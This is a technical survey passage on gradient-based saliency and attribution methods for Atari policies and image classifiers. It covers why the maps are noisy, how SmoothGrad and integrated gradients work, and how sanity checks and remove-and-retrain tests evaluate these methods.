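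A network with such ripples in thousands of pixel directions would produce a map full of scattered bright pixels, and a slightly different input would scatter them differently. Smilkov and colleagues looked for this in an image classifier in 2017. They added faint random noise to a photograph in small steps and tracked the derivatives for one pixel. A person could not tell the first image from the last, and the classifier labelled every image correctly, but the derivatives changed substantially relative to the largest value in the map. They conjectured that these essentially meaningless local variations cause the noise in saliency maps. They did not rule out that the scattered pixels are central to the network's decision.

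### Jumps at the borders of linear regions

A network of linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear. All inputs that produce the same pattern of active ReLUs form a *linear region*, and the Jacobian jumps at the border between two regions. In the two-pixel policy, the derivative of z_R with respect to x2 is 1 at x2 = 0.99 and 0 at x2 = 1.01. The logit rises by only 0.01 between these points, but the pixel goes from bright to black in the saliency map.

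In a larger network, the derivative of a logit with respect to a pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is on, and nothing otherwise. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) uses this sum to trace how input noise alters the maps of a convolutional network. It also shows what happens at a border. When ReLU k switches on, the map for action a gains

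(∂z_a/∂h_k) · (∂u_k/∂x)

where u_k is the input to the ReLU and h_k its output. The logit does not jump, because u_k is zero at the border. The factor ∂u_k/∂x is the pattern of pixels that drives the unit, so a unit in the first convolutional layer changes a small patch of the map, while a unit in a fully connected layer can change the whole screen at once.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tested how much the sharp corner of the ReLU contributes to the noise. They trained convolutional classifiers that were identical in design except for the activation function, which was either a ReLU or ln(1 + e^(su))/s, a smooth function that approaches the ReLU as s grows. They stopped training at a set accuracy on each dataset to keep the comparison fair. They measured the graininess of each map by its expected frequency,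 the power-weighted average of its spatial frequencies. On four image datasets, with ten random seeds each, the maps became grainier as s increased. On one set of photographs, the expected frequency was 0.390 with ReLUs and 0.202 with s = 0.9, in the paper's units. Since little besides the activation function changed, this is good evidence that the ReLU's corner causes a large part of the grain in trained classifiers.

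### Shattered gradients

Borders between regions would matter less if the gradients on either side were similar. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) calculated how similar a network's gradients are at two different inputs, for untrained, fully connected ReLU networks with random weights.

The calculation counts paths. With random, independent weights, two different paths are uncorrelated, so only paths that are active for both inputs contribute to the correlation. Suppose that each input switches on half the units in every layer and that a quarter of the units are on for both, as if coin flips decided. After L layers, a fraction 1/2^L of the paths is active for a given input and 1/4^L for both, so

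correlation = (1/4^L) / (1/2^L) = 1/2^L

At 24 layers that is about 0.00000006, and the gradient at one input gives no information about the gradient at another.

In a residual network, each layer adds its result to its own input, so the gradient can also bypass the layer. Each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by 2 and the covariance by 3/2, so the correlation falls more slowly, as (3/4)^L over L layers. Many residual networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input across a batch of examples. If the network multiplies each layer's contribution by a factor β as well, the correlation falls only roughly as 1/(β√L). For a residual network of 100 layers with β = 0.1, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7, while the correlation in a plain network of that depth is indistinguishable from zero.

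They also plotted the gradients of small networks that take one number and return one number. With a single hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise. Convolutional networks given CIFAR-10 photographs behaved in much the same way. Their gradients had visible structure at 2 layers, which soon disappeared with depth in plain networks but was still present at 50 layers in residual networks.

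### Grid patterns from strides and pooling

Some of the noise in a gradient map is regular, because convolutional networks shrink the image as it passes through and the backward pass spreads the derivatives back out. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each block of pixels, so the backward pass sends the whole derivative to the position that held that value and zero to the rest of the block. Average-pooling divides the derivative equally across the block.

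In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found a checkerboard pattern in the gradients of ResNet50, a 50-layer classifier, after they passed backward through its max-pooling layers. The share of fine detail in the gradient jumped at each of these layers. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so the pattern comes from the architecture rather than training. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced the pattern.

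Atari policies usually shrink the image with strided convolutions, in which the filter moves several pixels at a time. A filter three pixels wide that moves two at a time covers some pixels once and their neighbours twice. If every weight and every incoming derivative were 1, the backward pass would give gradients of 1, 2, 1, 2 along a row. The first layer of the original DQN has filters eight pixels wide and a stride of four, which covers every pixel equally often except near the edge. But which weights are applied to a pixel still depends on its position in the four-pixel cycle, so the gradient map can still contain a grid. Muzellec and colleagues studied strides in a classifier and did not examine whether the DQN's maps contain such a grid.

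They also tested whether the fine detail is useful by removing the high frequencies from the gradient and using the rest to predict how the output would change when the input changed. The predictions were nearly as accurate as with the full gradient, and better than with a gradient of zeros, a shuffled gradient or random numbers. Most of the fine detail therefore seems unnecessary for predicting the effect of ordinary changes to a photograph. It may matter more in a game, since the ball in Pong is only a few pixels wide and a filter that removes fine detail would blur it too.

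### From deep classifiers to shallow policies

A typical Atari policy has three or four convolutional layers, often followed by a fully connected one. For four layers, the formula for plain networks gives a correlation of 0.06, but this applies to unrelated inputs, such as two random photographs. Successive observations in a game share most of their pixels. If a fraction c of the units that are on for one observation stay on for the next, counting paths in the same way gives a correlation of c^L. The last column of the table assumes c = 0.95, a value chosen for illustration.

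| Layers | Plain network, unrelated inputs | Residual network without normalisation, unrelated inputs | Plain network, 95% of active units unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 24 | 0.00000006 | 0.001 | 0.29 |

So an untrained policy should give fairly similar maps from one frame to the next if it is shallow, but not if it is deep. Training changes the weights, so the assumption that paths are uncorrelated may no longer hold. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training but did not show it. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that in trained classifiers, depth had little effect on how quickly the power falls off at high frequencies. The two results don't conflict, because the second is about the grain within one map, while shattering is about how similar the maps are at different inputs. Together they suggest that having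 few layers may make a policy's maps steadier over time but no less grainy.

In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) studied trained policies with one to four hidden layers that controlled simulated bodies, such as a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah. They recorded which ReLUs were on at each state and counted the region borders crossed along a trajectory, including those on the straight lines between successive states. Along the finished HalfCheetah policy's path, the number of crossings rose by about 50% during training. The number of borders per unit of distance depended mainly on the number of neurons in the network and only slightly on its depth.

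Training therefore did not remove the borders from the states these policies visit. This casts some doubt on whether trained policies have smoother gradients, but the evidence is limited because a count of borders does not measure how much the gradient jumps at each one. The policies also took state vectors that describe the body directly, rather than pixels, as input. None of the 2025 and 2026 analyses discussed here repeats the count on a policy that plays from the screen, although the same procedure would work there.

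Reinforcement learning may add other causes of noise, but these are conjectures that no measurements support. An agent is trained only on screens from its own game, so training does not directly constrain how the network responds to pixel changes that never occur there. The gradient still includes those responses. For example, if a pixel is always black, with the value 0, the weights that multiply it receive no updates. In a fully connected first layer, these weights would keep their random initial values and could add noise to every map. Convolutional filters share their weights across the screen, which probably makes the effect weaker in an Atari policy. A DQN also learns from targets that depend on its own changing estimates, which might leave small fluctuations in the learned function that fixed targets would have smoothed out.

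### Flicker between frames

Viewers of videos of agents often report that the maps flicker. Some of this comes from rescaling each frame or switching to another action's row, but the row itself can also change. Let δ be the difference between two successive observations. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, describe the change in a gradient map with the first-order approximation

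J(x + δ) − J(x) ≈ Hδ

Here J is the Jacobian row for one logit, and H is that logit's matrix of second derivatives, with entries H_ij = ∂²z_a/∂x_i∂x_j. The value of pixel i in the map changes by Σ_j H_ij δ_j, so a pixel can become bright in the map because something moved elsewhere on the screen. For a stack of four frames, H has almost 800 million entries, but one can compute Hδ without building the full matrix by holding δ fixed and differentiating the scalar J·δ with another backward pass.

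Some flicker is meaningful. If a logit were x1·x2, its derivative with respect to x1 would be x2, so the map at the first pixel should change whenever the second pixel does. A policy that responds to the distance between ball and paddle needs such interactions. The matrix H contains both these interactions and any meaningless ripples, and a viewer can't tell them apart from a flickering video.

In a ReLU network, every second derivative is zero inside a linear region, so the formula, taken literally, predicts no flicker. The gradient changes only in jumps at the borders between regions. H therefore makes sense only for a smoothed version of the network, or as an average over a step that crosses many borders.

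Even for a smooth function, the formula Hδ is accurate only when the step is small. The second derivative of the rippled function f reaches 10,000. For a step of 0.0001, the formula correctly predicts that the gradient can change by about 1. For a step of 0.01, it predicts a change of up to 100, but the gradient can never change by more than 20. A white ball moving across a black screen changes some pixels by their full range, which is a large step, so Hδ is better for explaining how flicker arises than for predicting how strong it will be.

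### Many tiny gradients

Pixels that look black in a map can still matter together. Suppose that the 28,224 inputs of an Atari policy have a mean absolute gradient of 0.001 and that every input moves by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the logit. To first order, the logit rises by

28,224 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.28

which is enough to move a choice between two tied actions from 0.50 to 0.57. Fifty bright pixels with derivatives a hundred times larger would together contribute only 0.05. If all the tiny derivatives were equal in size and the inputs moved up or down at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical shift would be 168 times smaller, about 0.0017. A network can therefore be steady under random noise and still respond strongly to a faint, coordinated pattern that no part of the map highlights.

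Ghorbani and colleagues apply the same addition to the map itself. For a single unit, S = g(w·x), a small change δ alters the derivative with respect to each pixel by the relative amount

(w·δ) g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ becomes ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which grows with the number of pixels. But a single unit is too simple to explain why the saliency map changes. Its map changes by the same proportion at every pixel, so dividing the map by its total removes the change. For the bright areas to move, the network needs several units whose patterns grow and shrink separately.

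Real classifiers have many such units. In 2017 Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs that a small convolutional network, SqueezeNet, classified correctly, and changed every pixel value at random by plus or minus 8, about 3% of the usual range. The predicted labels stayed the same and the confidence barely changed, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 pixels ranked most important remained in the top 1,000. This was true for plain gradients and for two other attribution methods.

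That number is less bad than it sounds, because two random selections of 1,000 pixels from an image of about 50,000 would share only 2%. A good deal of the ranking may therefore have survived. Ghorbani and colleagues also report in an appendix that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and mostly disturbed local patches. This is reassuring for someone who only wants to know roughly where a map is bright, but less so for someone studying a policy, where the question may be whether the network responds to a ball two pixels wide.

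Deliberately chosen changes altered the maps far more. Ghorbani and colleagues searched for them in up to 300 small steps, each chosen to move the map further from the original, and kept the version that altered the map most without changing the label. In one case, the map of a trailer truck moved from the truck to a cloud above it. The search needs second derivatives, which are zero in a ReLU network, so they found each change using a smoothed copy of the network, and the changes also worked on the original. On CIFAR-10 images, the directions that altered the map most were nearly at right angles to those that altered the prediction most, which helps explain why one could change without the other.

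The smaller CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than the ImageNet photographs, as the argument about dimensions predicts. An Atari observation has more numbers than a CIFAR-10 image and fewer than an ImageNet photograph, so a policy might fall between the two in difficulty, but the networks and images differ in too many other ways to rely on that. Ghorbani and colleagues add that the maps before and after an attack are both correct, since each gives the network's sensitivity at its own input, so the instability lies in the network. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) still finds noisy, diffuse maps in ordinarily trained classifiers and steadier ones after adversarial training. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves for two-layer networks why such training should also make maps sparser.

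### SmoothGrad

If the gradient fluctuates around a useful average, one can estimate the average. Smilkov and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name SmoothGrad. One makes n copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and averages the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ_k M(x + ε_k), with ε_k drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here M is the ordinary signed gradient. Moving x moves all the noisy copies together, so averaging and differentiating can change places:

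E[∇f(x + ε)] = ∇E[f(x + ε)] = ∇f_σ(x)

The function f_σ is f blurred by a Gaussian. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes SmoothGrad as a Monte Carlo estimate of the gradient of a noise-smoothed model. As the number of samples grows, the map converges to the exact gradient of that smoothed model, which approximates the gradient of the network the agent runs.

On the rippled function, blurring multiplies a wave of frequency ω by e^(−ω²σ²/2) and leaves the straight line alone, which gives

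f_σ′(x) = 1 + 10·e^(−(1000σ)²/2)·cos(1000x)

With σ = 0.001, the derivative still swings between about −5 and 7. With σ = 0.003, it stays between 0.89 and 1.11, and with σ = 0.005 the ripple is negligible. SmoothGrad therefore recovers the slope of 1 that we would measure over a larger change in x.

Averaging reduces the noise slowly. The individual derivatives have a standard deviation of about 7, so the average of 50 samples has a standard error of 1, as large as the slope. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes 5,000 samples. Smilkov and colleagues saw little visible improvement beyond 50 samples on photographs, perhaps because a viewer's eye also averages over neighbouring pixels. One must also average the signed derivatives before taking an absolute value. The average of |f′(x)| is about 6.4 however many samples one takes, because positive and negative swings no longer cancel.

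For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. They chose these values by looking at the maps, but a map that looks better may describe the network less well. On a game screen, that much noise adds visible speckle, which the policy was not trained on. If the policy chooses different actions on the noisy screens, f_σ is a poor substitute for f. This can easily be checked by running the policy on the noisy copies and comparing its actions with those on the original screen.

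Mehrpanah and colleagues tried to quantify the discrepancy. In the classifier with ReLUs, SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency from 0.390 to 0.286, and they use the size of that drop as a proxy for lost faithfulness. In the classifier with the rounded activation, the drop was only about 0.005, because there was little high-frequency variation to remove. The proxy is debatable, since any method that removes high-frequency variation scores badly on it, while a method that scrambled the map without changing its expected frequency would score perfectly.

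The added noise also pushes some pixels out of the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise left in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples, which make up to 12.62% of the samples in its image classification experiment. The problem could be worse in games such as Breakout and Space Invaders, where most of the screen is black. A pixel with the lowest possible value leaves the range in half of the noisy copies. Clipping the values avoids impossible inputs, but the noise is then no longer Gaussian and the identity above no longer holds exactly.

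Averaging can also blur real features. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* reports that input noise shifts the position of patterns in a convolutional network's maps. If a bright spot lands in a slightly different place in each copy, the average shows a wide, faint spot. This may be a serious problem for a map that should distinguish the ball from the paddle just before they meet.

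SmoothGrad does little to correct saturation at the usual noise levels. In the two-pixel policy, the right logit is flat above x2 = 1, and the observation has x2 = 2. If pixels range from 0 to 2, 20% noise means σ = 0.4. The smoothed derivative equals the probability that the noise pushes x2 below 1, which is 0.006, so the second pixel stays almost black in the saliency map.

One can instead train the network to have a smoother gradient. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images also gave cleaner maps, and that combining this with SmoothGrad gave the cleanest. In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) repeatedly replace the input features that have the smallest gradients with random values during training, and penalise the network if its predictions change. Their maps were less noisy and accuracy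 was maintained, but an epoch of training on CIFAR-10 took about 75 seconds instead of 24. Both methods produce a new network, so they can't be used to explain an existing agent.

SmoothGrad works on an existing network but loses much of the gradient's speed advantage. An agent that acts on every fourth frame of a game running at 60 frames a second makes 900 decisions a minute. With 50 samples per decision, a minute of play takes 45,000 forward and backward passes. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes single heatmaps of agents as often noisy. It instead sums the values in each object's pixels and averages these sums over 50 inputs from the game. This should suppress much of the noise if the errors in different frames are independent. The result shows which objects the agent is sensitive to in general, but it doesn't explain any single decision.

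## Attribution methods for image classifiers and the controlled tests of them

SmoothGrad leaves the second pixel of the two-pixel policy almost black because an averaged gradient still measures sensitivity. Several methods from image classification change the calculation itself, some to measure contribution and others to get a cleaner picture. Like the plain gradient, they are *attribution methods*, which assign each input element a number for its part in an output. In 2017 and 2018, several groups tested such methods by changing the network, the pixel encoding or the training images in a known way and checking the effect on the maps.

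### What each method changes

*Gradient times input* multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel:

A_i = x_i · ∂z_a/∂x_i

At the observation (0.5, 2), multiplying the first pixel's value by its gradient gives 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the left logit, which is exactly how far that logit falls if the pixel is turned black. For the second pixel and the right logit, the product is 2 × 0 = 0, so the multiplication does not help with saturation here.

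*Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, or baseline, x′ to the actual input x. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*:

A_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂z_a/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For the two-pixel policy with baseline (0, 0), the line runs through the points (0.5α, 2α). The derivative of z_R with respect to x2 is 1 while 2α is below 1, which is the first half of the line, and 0 on the second half. The integral is therefore 1/2, and

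A_2 = (2 − 0) × 1/2 = 1

where the plain gradient gave 0. In practice a sum over points on the line replaces the integral. With 25 equally spaced points ending at the observation, 12 of them lie on the slope and the second pixel gets 0.96.

The attributions add up to z_a(x) − z_a(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Completeness fixes the total but not how it is divided among the pixels. For the function min(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, while the Shapley–Shubik method from economics gives each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

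Integrated gradients of a single logit are also affected by a common logit shift. Adding 5·x2 to both logits raises the second pixel's attribution for z_R from 1 to 11, although the policy stays the same. Attributions for the difference z_L − z_R don't change under this shift. They are 1 for the first pixel and −1 for the second, so the first contributes as much toward left as the second does toward right, which fits a policy that is undecided between the two.

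*Guided backpropagation* adds a condition at each ReLU in the backward pass. Besides the ReLU's input u, the number R coming back must itself be positive:

R_new = 1[u > 0] · 1[R > 0] · R

An older method, the deconvolutional network (DeconvNet), applies only the condition on R. In the two-pixel policy, the value passed back from z_R to the ReLU is always −1, so guided backpropagation gives the second pixel 0 at every brightness, even where z_R rises steadily with x2.

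*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, distributes the output's value instead of its derivative. The chosen output starts with a relevance equal to its own value, and each unit j passes its relevance R_j down to its inputs h_i in proportion to what they contributed to it:

R_i←j = (w_ij h_i / Σ_k w_kj h_k) · R_j

For a ReLU network without constant terms, this basic rule gives the same map as gradient times input. With constant terms, the map depends on how the rule treats them. For example, if the first 1 in z_R = 1 − ReLU(1 − x2) counts as a separate input, it gets all the relevance at x2 = 2 and the pixel gets none.

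Other versions of LRP count only the positive contributions, or weight positive and negative ones differently, and they behave quite differently from the basic rule. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) shows that with the positive-only rule, the product of the backward matrices approaches a rank-one matrix as the number of layers grows. Such a matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same pattern, so the map hardly depends on the class being explained. Sundararajan and colleagues also object that the chain rule does not hold for the finite differences LRP uses, so two networks that compute the same function can get different maps.

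*Grad-CAM* stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. It averages the derivatives over each feature map F^k to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero:

w_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂z_a/∂F^k_ij

map = ReLU(Σ_k w_k F^k)

Here Z is the number of positions in a feature map. The result is a small grid, which the user enlarges to the size of the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged grid by a guided backpropagation map to restore fine detail.

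The two-pixel policy has no convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM does not apply to it. The other methods give these values:

| Method | x1, for z_L | x2, for z_R | x2, for z_R, if x2 were 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| LRP, basic rule, constants as inputs | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

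### Randomising the weights

If a map stays the same after someone replaces the trained weights with random numbers, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this as a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They tested Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet, and smaller convolutional and fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They randomised the layers one after another, starting at the output, until no trained weights remained, which took 17 stages in Inception v3. In a separate run, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others.

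"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses three measures to compare the maps before and after randomizing the network's weights. The Spearman rank correlation, computed with both signed and absolute values, shows how similarly two maps rank the pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches. The third measure is the correlation between histograms of edge directions in the two maps.

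Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because they changed substantially, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because they stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. Their signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the correlation of absolute values stayed higher, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomized.

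Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set, and compared the resulting saliency maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. The maps from gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM differed between the two. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence when the network had been trained on shuffled labels.

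The bird remains visible whatever the gradient is because gradient times input and integrated gradients from a black baseline both multiply by the pixel values. An earlier paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that random and trained networks produce similar maps. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that the result for integrated gradients came from ignoring the signs of the attributions and including pixels whose attribution must be zero because they equal the baseline. When they corrected both, the maps of the random and trained networks were uncorrelated. The objection seems right about the method, but most published maps show absolute values, so a viewer can still mistake the map of a random network for that of a trained one.

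Adebayo and colleagues also analysed a network that applies one 3×3 filter and a ReLU, then sums over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs that take that pixel as input are on. In a uniform area they are all on or all off, so the gradient is constant there and changes at edges. The gradient can therefore outline an object even when the filter is random. In games with flat backgrounds and sharply drawn sprites, an outline around the ball need not be a result of training.

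### Why guided backpropagation recovers the image

Before "Sanity Checks" appeared, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) had explained the behaviour of guided backpropagation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They started with an untrained network that has N random filters, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer. For an image patch y, guided backpropagation adds up the filters w_i that fire on the patch, each multiplied by its output weight V_i if that weight is positive:

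(1/N) Σ_i max(0, V_i) · 1[w_i·y > 0] · w_i

Each filter has a part along y and a part at right angles to it. Over many random filters, the parts at right angles average out to zero. The parts along y do not, because only filters with a positive product w_i·y take part. If the weights have standard deviation c, the average is

E[1[w·y > 0] · w] = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

which is a copy of the patch, rescaled to a standard length. The overlapping patches then reassemble the image, whichever class one set out to explain. In the plain gradient the output weights keep their signs and average to zero, so the copies cancel and leave random noise.

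Small filters are essential to this effect. Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand 3×3 filters are enough to recover a colour image with an error below 0.1. In their experiments, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional one with 64 filters. The filters in a DQN's first layer are 8×8 and cover four frames, so each has 256 weights instead of 27, and the upper bound on the number of filters needed grows in proportion. An untrained Atari policy may therefore give a much rougher copy of the screen.

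In VGG-16, a trained classifier, guided backpropagation still recovers part of the image, but only part, because the convolutional filters respond only to certain patches, such as those containing edges. Nie and colleagues argue that the result hardly depends on the class because the first fully connected layer then combines nearly identical maps. This analysis of the trained network is an approximation supported by experiments, whereas the result for random networks is a theorem for large N.

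They also measured the average distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes over 10,000 photographs. The distance was much larger for plain gradients than for guided backpropagation, which they took as evidence that the gradient is sensitive to the class. But the same was true in a VGG-16 with random weights, which has learned nothing about any class. Two unrelated noise maps are also far apart, so the distance is better evidence against guided backpropagation than for the gradient.

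### Whether passing or failing means much

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised the same problem about the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A procedure that drew fresh random numbers for every map would pass with almost perfect scores. Binder and colleagues proved this for SSIM, which is close to zero when two patches have no covariance. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient maps may score well partly for that reason, and methods with cleaner maps are at a disadvantage.

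They also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers ignore a pixel, the output does not depend on it, and the pixel should stay dark. In networks with skip connections, randomising one layer may have little effect. The class scores of a ResNet-34 remained clearly correlated with the original ones after one layer was randomised. These are good reasons not to rank methods by their scores halfway through the cascade, but they apply less to full randomisation, where no trained layer is left to determine which pixels matter. Guided backpropagation also failed that test, as the theory of Nie and colleagues predicts.

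Binder and colleagues found nearly the opposite ranking when they covered parts of each image with a blurred copy and measured how well each map predicted the change in the classifier's output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that both results arise because guided backpropagation and these versions of LRP filter out negative values during the backward pass, which aligns the map with the input. Such a map can find regions whose removal hurts the classifier's performance while remaining insensitive to the weights. If this is right, a good score on the blurring test does not show that a map depends on what the particular network learned.

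Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a map that highlights it can be correct for a trained network and still look the same for a random one. They designed three tasks in which the maps should differ. In the first, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In the second, each image contained a digit and sometimes a shape, and separate networks learned to name the digit or the shape. The third used pairs of photographs in which only one photograph determined the label. In all three tasks, the maps from guided backpropagation and the plain gradient differed between trained and random networks and highlighted the correct object.

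Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the weights, at least in some tasks. This is compatible with partial image recovery, because trained filters can suppress the patches a task does not need. But this dependence does not show that the method can distinguish two outputs of the same network, which a user comparing "left" with "right" needs. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to separate the methods, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats passing it as necessary but not sufficient.

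Recent evaluations confirm some of the 2018 results and revise others. *FedXCrop* (2026) repeated the test on a classifier of apple leaf diseases, using 40 images. The rank correlation for Grad-CAM fell to 0.39 when only the final classifier was random and to 0.18 when the whole network was. For SmoothGrad, it was 0.75 and then 0.81 while the top two stages were random, and fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only after the randomisation reached earlier layers. This qualifies the favourable result for SmoothGrad under shuffled labels, though 40 images is a small sample. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found that maps from SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, barely changed when the last three layers of a VGG-16 were random, with a rank correlation of about 1.00.

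The choice of similarity measure can reverse the result of a randomisation test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all the weights of a transformer for medical images and found that the network's built-in map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original. Yet the two maps shared only 10.9% of their top tenth of patches, about what chance would give. Smooth maps with only positive values have a high cosine similarity almost automatically. Integrated gradients had the lowest cosine similarity, at 0.628. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism of it and reports rank correlations and edge histograms instead.

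### Shifting the input

A change in how a computer stores an image should not change the explanation. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a copy for images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that values ran from −1 to 0, and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate:

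b_new = b_old − w·m, with m = −1 for every pixel

Both networks classify every digit identically, with 98.3% accuracy, and have the same gradients. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation therefore gave identical maps for both. Gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different maps for the two networks. SmoothGrad gave identical maps only when the method it averaged did.

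The same shift turns the two-pixel observation (0.5, 2) into (−0.5, 1), with z_L = 2(x1 + 1) and z_R = 1 − ReLU(−x2). The derivatives are still 2 and 0. Gradient times input for the first pixel changes from 1 to −1. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) changes from 1 to −1 for the first pixel and from 1 to 0 for the second, because z_R is now constant for x2 ≥ 0. With the baseline (−1, −1), which is black in the new encoding, integrated gradients again gives both pixels 1.

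Integrated gradients with a black baseline passed the digit test for the same reason. Kindermans and colleagues then added patterns to the images instead of shifting every pixel by the same amount. A shift in the form of a checkerboard made integrated gradients fail with every baseline they tried. For a particular digit, they also chose the shift so that gradient times input produced a hand-drawn cat:

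m = (desired map) / (gradient) − x

The shift was limited to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat also appeared in the maps of integrated gradients and LRP. PatternAttribution, which derives its reference from the covariance of the data, was not affected.

One can object that the two explanations compare the digit with different pictures, because a pixel value of zero means black in the original encoding and white in the shifted one. If the baseline shifts along with the data, x − x′ stays the same, every point on the line between them corresponds to the same image as before, and integrated gradients gives the same map, even for the cat. Kindermans and colleagues concede that normalising the data to undo the shift would let many methods pass, but this would not cover every possible transformation. In practice, a baseline should be chosen as an image with a known meaning,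 such as an empty screen, rather than as a list of zeros. Passing the test is weak evidence in favour of a method, since guided backpropagation passed as easily as the gradient.

### Removing pixels and retraining

One way to test a saliency map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and measure the drop in the classifier's accuracy. However, accuracy may drop simply because the damaged images look unlike anything in the training set. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) therefore retrained the classifier on the damaged images before measuring its accuracy, a procedure they named remove-and-retrain, or ROAR.

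For each map, they replaced between 10% and 90% of the pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, starting with the highest-ranked ones. They then trained five new ResNet-50 networks from scratch on each altered dataset. A good map should remove the information the classifier needs, so lower accuracy after retraining is better. The controls were a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which finds edges without using the network at all. On ImageNet, where the unaltered network reached 76.68%, some of the results were:

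| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65% | 69.13% | 63.53% |
| Sobel edge filter | 72.89% | 71.61% | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 72.94% | 70.97% | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17% | 72.03% | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29% | 71.18% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.35% | 41.55% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 69.24% | 39.23% | 10.41% |

The random ranking shows why retraining matters. When only a random tenth of each image is kept, a network classifies 63.53% of the images correctly after retraining on such images, and 0.5% without it.

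Hooker and colleagues conclude that gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation are no better than guessing which pixels matter, although in their figures guided backpropagation beat the random ranking at 10% on all three datasets. More importantly, they ranked pixels from the largest positive value to the largest negative value, whereas most saliency maps show absolute values. When they squared the values, which ranks pixels by magnitude, all three methods slightly outperformed the random ranking.

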